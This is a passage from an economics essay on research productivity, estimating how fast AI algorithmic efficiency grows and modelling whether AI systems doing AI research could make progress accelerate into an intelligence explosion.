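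*Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2023) seemed to show a more general loss of originality in scientific papers. The study gave a paper a high score if later papers cited it without also citing the work it built on, and average scores fell steeply after 1945. Critics led by Holst found that papers with no recorded references get the highest score, and that such records, many of them database errors, were much more common in the early years. Reference lists have also grown longer, which lowers scores because later papers are more likely to cite both a paper and its predecessors. Park and colleagues maintain that a decline remains after adjustments, but its size is too uncertain to support any of the explanations here.

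### Would more researchers restore growth?

Suppose a country doubles its research effort and keeps it at the new level. With a β of 3.1 and no duplication, TFP growth doubles at first but gradually returns to its old path, leaving TFP about 25 per cent higher than it would otherwise be. Better institutions that doubled each researcher's output would have the same effect, because the idea production function multiplies research effort by output per researcher. Even if bad institutions caused part of the decline, reforming them would raise growth only temporarily unless β is zero.

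If research were merely spread over more products, and the number of products depended on the population rather than the number of researchers, doubling research would permanently double growth. This is the most hopeful case for research subsidies and the one the field data most clearly contradict.

If markets are the problem, more researchers would help only a little. Fort and colleagues find that a firm that doubles its R&D gets about 39 per cent more patents. Patents predict between 1 and 4 percentage points of sales growth every five years, so doubling R&D would add at most about 0.3 points a year, even if the link is causal. The estimate leaves out any benefit to other firms. Stronger competition might achieve more, but its effect would also run out. In the two-firm example, average productivity can never exceed the better firm's 120.

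Falling average ability makes the source of new researchers important. The share of Americans who do research more than doubled between 1960 and 2017, but if their average ability halved, total research ability per member of the labour force rose by only about a fifth. Most of the increase in total research ability would then have come from growth in the labour force. Recruiting a larger share of the same population would lower average ability further, while population growth with the same share in research would not.

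## How much research effort AI progress has taken

AI laboratories have expanded their research much faster than chipmakers or seed companies did. On the best available figures, their research effort roughly triples every year. Estimates of how fast the technology improves range from a factor of 1.5 to a factor of 10 a year, so the return to research, r, could be from well below one to above two.

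### Staff, chips and AI agents

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects most of the public evidence on the inputs to AI research. Staff at the leading laboratories has grown by a factor of 2 to 3 each year, according to two estimates. One, by the research institute Epoch AI, covers 2023 to 2025. The other covers OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers of ChatGPT and Claude, from 2022 to 2024. Both count all employees, so they overstate the growth in research if a laboratory hires salespeople faster than scientists.

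The world's AI computing capacity has grown faster still, by about 3.3 times a year, doubling every seven months. Growth in the supply of new chips does not appear to be slowing. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the AI processors that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 had twice the total computing power of those it shipped in the second, although one quarter from one supplier is weak evidence about the yearly trend.

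Most of the computing power that AI laboratories use for R&D goes to experiments. In 2024 OpenAI used about 90 per cent of it for trial runs and other work that did not directly produce a released model, and the other 10 per cent for final training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar proportions for Chinese companies. Measuring research effort by the computation used to train released models therefore greatly underestimates it.

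To combine staff and chips into one measure of effort, Cunningham and colleagues weight the growth of each input by its share of R&D spending. A laboratory that wants the most research for its money will shift its budget between people and chips until the last dollar achieves equally much on either. At that point, 1 per cent more of an input raises research effort by that input's share of spending. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If computing power accounts for the rest, the calculation runs as follows:

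1. Staff growth of 2.5 times a year is a continuous rate of ln 2.5, or 0.92. A third of that is 0.31.
2. Growth in computing power of 3.3 times a year is a rate of ln 3.3, or 1.19. Two-thirds of that is 0.80.
3. The rates add up to 1.10, and e^1.10 is 3.0, so research effort triples every year.

Cunningham and colleagues also assume a tripling. If staff doubled or tripled each year, the result would only change to 2.8 or 3.2.

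Cunningham and colleagues leave AI systems that work as research staff out of this calculation because no laboratory publishes what it spends on them. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run AI models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, which means it started at 1 per cent or less. Even a small share would matter at that rate of growth. If coding models accounted for 5 per cent of R&D spending over those six months, research effort was growing nearly fivefold a year instead of threefold.

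More computing power for coding models does not guarantee more research. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives one measure of results, the share of working days on which contributors to OpenAI's coding tool Codex added code that represented a very large amount of work. That share rose from about 2 per cent in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8 per cent a year later. This is a clear rise, but much less than 100-fold, and writing code is only part of research.

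### How to measure better algorithms

AI models can improve through better methods or more computation. Algorithmic efficiency, A, measures the contribution of methods alone. If a new technique lets a laboratory reach last year's capability with half the training computation, A has doubled.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated its growth from 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023. All had scores on standard collections of text, which show how well a model predicts the next word. The starting point is a scaling law, an equation that links a model's prediction error L to its number of adjustable parameters N and the amount of training text D:

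L = E + a/N^p + b/D^q

E is the error that remains however large the model gets, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues then assumed that better methods have the same effect as extra parameters and extra text. For example, a model from 2020 might predict as well as a 2015 design with four times the parameters and eight times the text. The researchers fitted the equation to the 231 models to estimate how fast these equivalent gains in parameters and text grew each year.

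Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of training text, so the growth rates of the two add up. If better methods double the effective number of parameters every 24 months and the effective amount of text every 12 months, algorithmic efficiency doubles every 8 months. Ho and colleagues found a similar rate, with the computation needed for a given score halving about every 8 months (95 per cent confidence interval 5 to 14 months). This means efficiency nearly tripled each year, within a range of 1.8 to 5.3 times.

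Even this interval may be too narrow. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an Epoch AI essay by the same researcher, Anson Ho, gives a range of 1.5 to 64 times a year after a data update. His own best guess is now 10 times a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

### Why the estimates disagree

The estimates differ partly because they cover different stages of training. The 2024 figure covers pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, but not post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions or reason through a problem. The essay cites an estimate that the first reasoning models brought roughly a tenfold efficiency gain on some tests. Its figure of 10 times a year is meant to cover both stages, but laboratories publish too little about post-training for anyone to establish a trend.

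Better data may explain more of the progress than better algorithms do. Developers now filter their training text heavily and often use larger models to write some of it. In an early example, a small model called DistilBERT learned from a larger one and kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 per cent of the training computation. That 3 per cent excludes the computation used to train the larger model, so the apparent gain of more than 30-fold is overstated.

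The statistical methods add further uncertainty. A simple method tracks how much computation AI models have used over time to reach a given level of capability. With few models to compare, the results can be absurd. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training computation, which implies a 244-million-fold (5^12) improvement per year. More elaborate statistical models, including the one in the 2024 paper, avoid such results by assuming that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this false assumption could bias the estimates in either direction, and that true growth could be as much as nine times slower than one of these estimates.

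Several rough checks give lower figures than 10:

- The open model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training computation as GPT-3 but scored much higher on a general-knowledge test. Epoch AI calculates from this that efficiency rose 2 to 5 times a year.
- Cunningham and colleagues note that the training needed to match GPT-2, a model from 2019, had fallen 700-fold by 2026. That works out at 2.5 times a year.
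- *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a guess of about 4 times a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and a separate estimate of about 3 times based on prices.

These checks favour a rate between 2 and 5 for methods that outsiders can observe. A rate of 10 is possible if post-training has improved very quickly, but that estimate relies more on judgement. Epoch AI estimates that the price of AI falls 13-fold a year, but that figure also reflects cheaper chips and stronger competition.

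### Gains that grow with the size of the model

Some inventions save more computation in large models than in small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with its predecessor, the LSTM. As Epoch AI describes the results, a modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM when training used 10^15 arithmetic operations, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If the pattern continues to 10^23 operations, close to the amount used to train leading models a few years ago, the Transformer would be more than 20,000 times as efficient.

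At that scale, the switch to Transformers accounts for 72 per cent of the total 20,000-fold gain, measured logarithmically. That means the switch contributed about 1,250-fold and everything else 16-fold. Most of the remainder came from one discovery, that developers had been using too little training text for the size of their models. The many smaller inventions that Gundlach and colleagues tested added little.

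These results make research productivity harder to measure, because efficiency can seem to rise without any new research. Between the two sizes above, each tenfold increase in computation multiplied the Transformer's advantage by about 2.6. Cunningham and colleagues report that the computation used to train leading models has grown 4 to 5 times a year. If the pattern held throughout, the Transformer's measured efficiency would have nearly doubled every year even without any later inventions. Crediting the whole gain to research effort would then overestimate r.

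The evidence for this is still limited. The experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, and at 10^17 for LSTMs, so the 20,000-fold figure relies on extrapolating the trend by at least five powers of ten. Epoch AI observes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training computation, which is easier to explain by better data than by gains from scale. Another interpretation, suggested by Cunningham and colleagues, is that laboratories may have looked for methods that work well in large models because they expected to build such models, and could have found different methods if computing power had been scarce.

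### What the figures imply for r

If algorithmic efficiency and research effort both keep tripling every year, the ratio of their growth rates, r, is ln 3 / ln 3, or 1. Cunningham and colleagues use this as their central value. The table repeats the calculation for other estimates of efficiency growth, with effort still tripling every year. The last two columns are calculated from the published growth rates, and the final one assumes that the duplication parameter λ is 1.

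| Estimate | Growth in efficiency per year | r | Research needed for each doubling, compared with the one before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 | 6.5 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues, frontier models | 2.5 times | 0.8 | 2.3 times |
| Ho and colleagues | 3 times | 1.0 | 2.0 times |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5 times | 1.1 | 1.8 times |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10 times | 2.1 | 1.4 times |

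The growth rates are the ones Cunningham and colleagues list. Epoch AI gives slightly lower rates for two rows: 2.23 times a year for frontier models in the work by Gundlach and colleagues, and 3 times a year for Whitfill and colleagues. Epoch AI's range around its own best guess is 2 to 50 times a year, which would put r between 0.6 and 3.6. Whether r is above or below one matters most if AI systems take over the research, because the number of AI systems could then grow with the technology itself.

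If efficiency and research effort both keep tripling every year, research productivity falls by two-thirds a year, halving in under eight months. For chips, it fell by only 6.8 per cent a year.

Most of this difference comes from how fast the AI industry has grown. The amount of research each doubling takes is a better guide to how quickly easy gains run out. If r is 1, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes twice as much research as the last, whereas each doubling of transistor counts took 14 per cent more. Easy gains would therefore run out faster in AI research than they did in chip research, but more slowly than in the US economy as a whole, where a β of 3.1 means each doubling of TFP takes more than eight times as much research as the last.

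### Why chips and AI are hard to compare

The chip figures are total R&D spending divided by wages, whereas the AI figures measure computing power directly. Computing power gets cheaper every year while wages rise, so a constant budget would appear as growing effort in the AI figures but shrinking effort in the chip figures.

Suppose a laboratory doubles its spending in a year, with a third going to staff and the rest to computing power. Wages rise by 4 per cent and computing power becomes 30 per cent cheaper. Research effort grows by a factor of 1.9 if the whole budget is divided by wages, as is done for chips, but by 2.5 if staff and computing power are counted separately. If efficiency triples, r is 1.7 on the first method and 1.2 on the second. Neither method is wrong, but r for AI will be lower if computing power is counted separately than if it is calculated as it is for chips.

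The AI figures also follow a few young companies for two or three years, while the chip figures cover 41 companies over four decades. A new company's research grows quickly because it starts from almost nothing, as Intel's did in the 1970s. If a broader measure of AI research only doubled each year, a threefold efficiency gain would give an r of 1.6.

Spending on data could push r the other way. AI companies pay billions of dollars for training data, much of it written or checked by people at outside firms. If better data counts as progress, the work of producing it should count as research effort. The estimates above include much of the improvement from better data but leave out that work.

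### Evidence from other kinds of software

Longer records exist for other software. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, studied the chess program Stockfish, whose volunteer developers test each proposed change in a large number of games. The researchers measured research effort by the number of tests per day, and output by gains in playing strength, which they converted into savings in computation by treating about 99 rating points as a doubling of efficiency.

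Between 2013 and 2024, Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and testing by 23 per cent. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4. But when Erdil and colleagues fitted the whole idea production function to 255 observations, they estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. At that value, the growth in testing could sustain efficiency growth of only about 19 per cent a year in the long run, just over a third of the actual rate. Part of the gain came in a jump in 2020, when the developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions.

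The estimate of r for AI could be wrong in the same way, because it also comes from dividing two growth rates. The error is probably smaller, because a field whose research effort grows quickly also approaches its long-run rate of progress quickly. In the model, the gap between the current and long-run rates shrinks by roughly two-thirds every 1/(λ·g_S) years, where g_S is the growth rate of research effort. That period is about 11 years for Stockfish. For AI, with effort tripling yearly, it is under one year if λ is one and a little over two years if λ is as low as in chess.

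Stockfish also provides a rare measured value for λ. The estimate is 0.39, so doubling the number of tests speeds up progress by about 31 per cent. The evidence that testing had any effect is fairly strong (p = 0.004). However, developers may run more tests when they have promising ideas, and Erdil and colleagues found no way to correct for this.

The data for four other kinds of software included only one average rate of progress for each and the number of researchers who had published on the subject.

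| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Estimated r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| SAT solvers (programs that test logical conditions) | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming (finding the best use of limited resources) | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |

With so little data, the results depend partly on Erdil and colleagues' starting assumptions, which centred on an r of one. Only the range for SAT solvers lies entirely above one. The estimates are compatible with an r near one for AI, but they hardly narrow down its value.

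Erdil and colleagues also re-examined the data that Bloom and colleagues used for the US economy. They got a similar r, about 0.25, but could not show statistically that research effort had affected TFP. The two series rise so smoothly together that 67 years of data are about as informative about the separate values of λ and β as three independent observations. The economy-wide estimate therefore relies on the prior belief that research drives growth. The test could easily miss a real effect, so the result doesn't show that research was useless. Recent AI trends are just as smooth and cover far fewer years.

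### When a test runs out of room

Some critics of AI measure its progress by test scores instead of efficiency. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, charts spending on AI against yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects. Annual spending rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain fell from 16.1 percentage points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. He takes this as a sign of diminishing returns. Dividing the gains by the spending would suggest that a dollar bought about a twentieth as much progress at the end of the period as at the start.

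Most of that fall comes from the test, because scores cannot exceed 100 per cent. A model that rises from 50 to 66.1 per cent gains 16.1 points and eliminates about a third of its errors. A later model that rises from 88 to 91.6 per cent gains only 3.6 points, but also eliminates nearly a third of the remaining errors. Once models score 95 per cent, no discovery can add more than 5 points, and the measured return on spending must approach zero whatever happens to the technology.

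MMLU can also be used to measure progress by fixing a score and comparing how much computation models need to reach it. Epoch AI did this with GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b and found an efficiency gain of 2 to 5 times a year. Another option is to combine many tests of different difficulty, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher on that index than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when MMLU scores had little room left to rise.

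El Louadi is right that spending has risen steeply, and research productivity in AI has fallen by the standard definition. But his chart can't show how far productivity has fallen, because the spending figures come partly from firms that track investment in AI companies, and much of that money pays for things other than better models.

### Are AI researchers crowding into the same topics?

If many more researchers work on the same few ideas, duplication could lower λ even while good ideas remain plentiful elsewhere. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, looked for such crowding in 7.2 million computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025. They picked out the most distinctive words in each abstract and measured how concentrated the use of those words was with the Gini coefficient, which is zero if all the words are used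 equally and approaches one if a few words account for nearly all the use.

The coefficient was flat for decades, then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in the eight years after 2017, when researchers introduced the Transformer. AI's share of computer-science papers grew from 40 to more than 55 per cent over the same period. Lu and colleagues also identified 918,862 switches by authors between AI, computer systems and theory, of which 54 per cent were into AI. Some of the growth in AI research has therefore come from drawing researchers away from neighbouring fields that might have supplied it with new ideas.

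Lu and colleagues tracked the supply of ideas by treating each noun that appeared in at least ten papers in two consecutive years as an idea. New ideas surged after AlexNet, the image-recognition model that started the current wave of AI in 2012, and again after the Transformer. The number of ideas in use reached a new high after each breakthrough but later fell, modestly after AlexNet and severely after the Transformer. This pattern resembles the resets in search models.

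The number of ideas has also begun to fall since large language models took off in 2022, but Lu and colleagues say this period is too short for a definite conclusion. The method itself could produce a dip at the end of the data, because a word first used in 2025 can't yet have appeared in two consecutive years.

Words are also an imperfect measure of ideas. A field that agrees on standard terms will use fewer nouns without having fewer ideas, and two teams that both write about "language models" can be trying very different approaches. Lu and colleagues also don't measure how much each paper improved AI. Attention is concentrated, which makes duplication more likely, but this isn't enough to estimate λ. Published papers may also miss much of the variety in current research, since the largest experiments take place inside companies that don't publish all their results.

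## When AI systems do AI research

Chipmakers and seed companies could expand their research only by paying for more people and equipment. An AI laboratory can also write software that runs more AI workers on the chips it already owns. Ekerdt and Wu think that growth in the number of American researchers lowered their average ability. Adding copies of a model need not have this effect, because each copy is as able as the first. All of this raises research effort, S, in the idea production function, but it doesn't change the depletion parameter β, because an easy improvement is gone once a person or a program has found it. The duplication parameter λ might even fall, because copies of one model may tend to pick the same projects.

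*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the resulting feedback loop, in which better AI systems enlarge the research workforce, which then builds still better AI systems. Earlier technologies had feedback loops too. Better chips run better chip-design tools, for example, yet research productivity in chips still fell. A feedback loop therefore doesn't guarantee accelerating progress, and the debate is about how strong this one is.

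### From Good's claim to a condition

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent" machine could design even better machines, and that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this does not follow if improvements get harder to find. Suppose each generation of machines does research twice as fast as the one before but takes three times as much research to build. The machines would keep designing better machines, but each generation would take 50 per cent longer to arrive than the last.

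Half a century later, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, worked out conditions under which automation would make growth accelerate. Their model divides work into many tasks, which machines gradually take over. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies the same structure to AI research and explains why the earlier economists stressed full automation. If machines do nine of ten essential tasks ever faster but the tenth still takes a person, the tenth task eventually limits how fast the work as a whole can go.

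### When research effort grows with the technology

The simplest case to work through is a laboratory where AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips.

1. The idea production function is g_A = α S^λ A^(−β), where A is algorithmic efficiency.
2. If A doubles, the same chips can do the work of twice as many AI researchers, so S is proportional to A. This assumes that models become cheaper to run as fast as they become cheaper to train.
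3. Putting A in place of S gives g_A = c A^(λ−β), where c is a constant.
4. The growth rate therefore rises with A if λ is greater than β, which is the same as a return to research, r, above one. It stays constant if the two are equal and falls if λ is smaller.

Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long. That factor is 0.87 when λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, and 1.23 when λ is 0.7 and β is 1. In the table, the first doubling takes 12 months in both cases.

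| Doubling | λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 (r = 1.5) | λ = 0.7, β = 1 (r = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 10.4 months | 14.8 months |
| Third | 9.1 months | 18.2 months |
| Fifth | 6.9 months | 27.6 months |
| Tenth | 3.4 months | 78 months |
| All ten together | 5.8 years | 30 years |

In the first case, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into 7.7 years, which is impossible for any real technology. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) call this pattern hyperbolic growth in *From AGI to ASI*, and note that frictions in finite systems typically bend it into an S-shaped curve long before the singularity. Nobody knows where the bend would come for AI research.

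A feedback loop too weak to cause an explosion can still speed up progress considerably. In the second case, A doubles almost five times in the same 7.7 years, a roughly 30-fold gain. With fixed research effort, each doubling would have taken twice as long as the last, and five doublings would have taken 31 years.

The ratio r determines whether progress speeds up, and the difference between λ and β determines how quickly. With λ at 0.3 and β at 0.2, r is still 1.5, but each doubling takes 93 per cent as long as the last, and the 7.7 years become 15. Knowing r exactly is therefore not enough to predict when the acceleration would happen.

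Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, also assume fully automated research. Tadepalli lists their range for r as 1 to 4, which they get by comparing how fast efficiency doubles in several fields with how fast research inputs grow. If r is 4 and λ is 0.6, each doubling would take 73 per cent as long as the last, while if r is 1, the pace would not change. Other published central estimates fall between 0.8 and 4, so the evidence leans towards acceleration once AI systems do all the research. It is less informative about the present, when they do only some of it.

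### The 15 per cent threshold

With partial automation, a 1 per cent gain in A may raise research effort by less than 1 per cent. If it raises effort by ε per cent, the condition for accelerating growth becomes r × ε > 1. Cunningham and colleagues split ε into two parts that researchers might be able to measure, which gives a product of three numbers:

- the return to research, r;
- the increase in research effort when AI models become more capable;
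- the increase in capability when algorithmic efficiency rises.

If the product exceeds one, the result is a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI progress speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human staff or chips. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and their calculation runs as follows:

1. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so r is 1.
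2. Across past models, the index rises by about 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of training computation. That is 4.5 points per doubling. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling efficiency has the same effect as doubling computation.
3. With r at 1, keeping up the pace after a doubling of efficiency takes twice the research effort. The 4.5 points must therefore double research effort.
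4. Spread over 4.5 points, a doubling is ln 2 / 4.5, or about 15 per cent per point.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. Under this model, Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues then estimate how much each point has raised engineers' productivity. In February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet together with its coding agent, studies had not established that AI helped engineers. Anthropic engineers who answered a later survey thought that Claude made them four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than 3.7 Sonnet, so the gain per point is ln 4 / 16 = 0.087, or about 9 per cent. The product of the three numbers is 0.56, well short of one.

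A product of 0.56 would still speed up progress substantially. Suppose outside inputs raise efficiency by 1 per cent. The better models then do enough extra research to raise it another 0.56 per cent, that gain leads to a further 0.32 per cent, and so on, for a total of 2.3 per cent. Each gain is smaller than the last, so the process would fade without more outside inputs. But if staff and chips kept growing at their usual rates, algorithmic efficiency would eventually improve 2.3 times as fast as it would without help from AI.

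### How firm is the threshold?

The 15 per cent depends directly on r, and estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows vary widely. The table changes only that growth rate and keeps Cunningham and colleagues' other numbers.

| Growth in efficiency per year | r | Extra research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5 times | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
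| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

At 10 times a year, Epoch AI's best guess, the threshold drops to 7 per cent. The 9 per cent estimate is then above it, which reverses the conclusion.

The index provides a partial check on how fast efficiency is growing. If training computation grows 4.5-fold each year, the best score should rise by about 17 points a year if efficiency triples annually and by 25 if it grows tenfold. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, which fits the tripling much better. But if training computation did not grow, a tenfold annual gain in efficiency would add 15 points a year and a tripling only 7, so the tenfold figure would fit better. Which figure is right therefore depends on how much computation laboratories have used to train their models since 2024, and they have published very little about that.

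### Why 9 per cent is probably too high

The fourfold productivity gain is based on engineers' own impressions, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely an overestimate. A survey of technical workers by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Even a doubling over 16 index points would be a gain of only 4 per cent per point.

Research as a whole gains less than engineers' productivity does, because laboratories spend much of their budget on experiments. If people account for a third of research spending and each becomes four times as productive, research effort rises by a factor of 4^(1/3), or about 1.6, which is 3 per cent per index point. If their productivity only doubles, the rise is about 1.5 per cent per point.

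If Anthropic's use of coding models grew roughly as fast as OpenAI's, part of the gain must also come from heavier use. An engineer who runs ten agents instead of one may get more done even if the agents are no better than before. The loop depends on the gain from better models, so crediting the whole gain to capability makes the loop look stronger than it is.

Although 9 per cent is probably too high as an average, it could be too low for the newest models. It is an average over 16 points, and the value of a point has probably risen. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Purely as an illustration, if the last four points had together doubled research effort, each would have been worth 17 per cent and the loop would already have passed the threshold.

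Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a second way to estimate the value of an index point, without surveys. A laboratory can get more AI research by using a better model or by running the same model more. Older research on this trade-off implies that one point is worth about 15 to 30 per cent more computing power for running AI workers. Multiplying that percentage by the share of the R&D budget spent on running them gives the increase in total research effort. For one point to raise total effort by 15 per cent, that share would have to be at least half. No laboratory publishes the share, but publishing it would be much easier than measuring productivity.

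### Better models and cheaper copies

All these calculations treat research effort as a single quantity, which implies that enough weak researchers could replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli objects that, on this logic, some number of first-year computer-science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can perform, from progress in efficiency, the amount of research that AI produces per unit of computing power on those tasks.

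Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers and AI can do nine-tenths of the tasks. If AI work becomes almost free, all 100 people can move to the remaining tenth. Research can then grow at most tenfold if the tasks are needed in fixed proportions, however many copies of the AI run. In Tadepalli's baseline, abundant work on some tasks can partly make up for scarce work on others, and the limit is about 370-fold. More capable AI raises this limit. But if the available chips can supply only as much work as 50 people, total research cannot exceed that of 150 people, even if AI can do every task.

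An explosion therefore requires the return to research to exceed one for each of the two kinds of progress.

Tadepalli calculates efficiency growth by combining four estimates of how quickly the computation needed for a fixed task falls. One estimate, which gets half the weight, uses the cost of running openly available models that reach a given score on a graduate-level science test, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The other three share the remaining weight and are based on training. Together they imply that efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Staff at leading laboratories grew by a factor of a little under 2.4. The return is the ratio of the logarithms of these two factors, 0.92/0.86, or 1.07.

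No published data series tracks the share of research tasks that AI can do. Tadepalli infers the trend from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

1. The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023.
2. About 46 per cent of that growth comes from better software, and the rest from more training computation.
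3. The lengths of the tasks that METR timed suggest that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work still left to people.
4. Together with the growth in research staff and the ease of substituting between tasks, this gives a return of 3.45.

Tadepalli then repeated the calculation 200,000 times with values drawn from the plausible range of each input. The return on efficiency exceeded one in 56 per cent of draws, the return on capability did in 85 per cent, and both exceeded one in 49 per cent. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges only span the published evidence.

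The result for efficiency is extremely sensitive to how it is calculated. One of the four estimates puts efficiency growth at only 9 per cent a year, because it excludes improvements that save more computation in larger models. Leaving out that estimate and sharing its weight between the other two training estimates raises the return from 1.07 to about 1.2. Counting experimental compute as part of research effort, as Cunningham and colleagues do, lowers the return to 0.8, so whether it is above or below one depends on how research effort is defined.

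The capability figure has a larger margin but rests on weaker evidence. The estimate that each doubling automates 60 per cent of the remaining work comes from only 15 tasks, all of which took people more than four hours. Including tasks of more than one hour cuts that estimate to 30 per cent and the return to about 1.4. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, unlike much research. Tadepalli's most useful finding is that the return to efficiency is the lower of the two in 80 per cent of draws. How fast models become cheaper to run therefore deserves at least as much attention as what they can do.

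Two of the model's simplifications could change its result in opposite directions. It leaves out experimental compute, which may limit research. And if AI became better than any person at choosing research directions, the model would count this only as greater efficiency, so it cannot represent an explosion that starts with superhuman judgement.

### Loops through the rest of the economy

The models discussed so far hold the supply of chips fixed. Over several years, better AI could also bring in the money to buy more chips and speed up research that improves them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models both effects. In the model, progress in one field of research raises research productivity in others, and higher output pays for more research in every field.

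A software loop too weak to cause an explosion alone can still contribute to one. If it had a strength of 0.8 and the loops through investment added 0.3, for example, the total of 1.1 would exceed the threshold of one. In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues calibrated to recent trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5 per cent of the research in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. The result holds even if people still do some tasks, provided that automation of those tasks advances fast enough.

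The simulation assumes full automation of software research from the outset, so its six years are not a forecast from today. Trammell and Korinek, in a review of the macroeconomics of AI, are more cautious about the effect of automating research alone. They find that fully automating production, so that machines can build more machines, would by itself dramatically raise growth. Automating R&D would speed up that transformation but might not cause it on its own.

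The evidence for the investment loop is stronger within AI companies than in the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, although investors still provide most of the money the companies spend. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years. On average, respondents expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years, a gain that would fund very little additional research.

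### What the laboratories report

AI laboratories have begun to publish their own measures of automation. In *Measurements for Understanding the Pace of AI Development Inside Frontier Labs*, Favaro and Wright (2026) divided Anthropic's model research into 378 task categories, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and used Anthropic's own models to rate how far AI had automated it. Anthropic has published the totals but not the task list or individual ratings, so outsiders cannot check the ratings. An earlier Anthropic article, *When AI Builds Itself* by Favaro and Clark (2026), gives figures for code and research decisions.

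| Measure at Anthropic | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI R&D that Claude "leads" under human supervision | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |
| Code merged per engineer per day | 1 (2024) | About 8 times as many lines (second quarter of 2026) |
| Research decisions in which Claude did better than people | 50% (models released in 2025) | 64% (April 2026) |

A rise from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months is very fast, but it does not mean that research is now much faster. Suppose Claude did that 26 per cent instantly and without supervision, and the staff moved to the remaining 74 per cent. If research requires these tasks in fixed proportions, total research would rise by a factor of 1/0.74, or 1.35. Research effort already triples each year, so laboratories would have reached the same increase in a little over three months anyway. Tadepalli's baseline assumes that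 tasks can substitute for one another more easily. The gain could then be as much as 2.2-fold, but only if AI work were unlimited.

The amount of code is also a poor measure of the amount of research. Engineers may merge longer or less important code when writing it takes almost no effort. If output per engineer had really risen eightfold in every part of research, progress should have sped up visibly.

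The pace of progress showed no sign of a sustained doubling by September 2026. If algorithmic efficiency normally accounts for about 40 per cent of the rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, and more training computation for the rest, doubling the pace of algorithmic progress would raise the index's growth from 14 points a year to about 20. Epoch AI's figures show a steady trend. The 2.3-fold speed-up implied by the 9 per cent estimate therefore looks too large, although an effect of that size would take a year or more to build up, and the heaviest use of AI in research is only months old.

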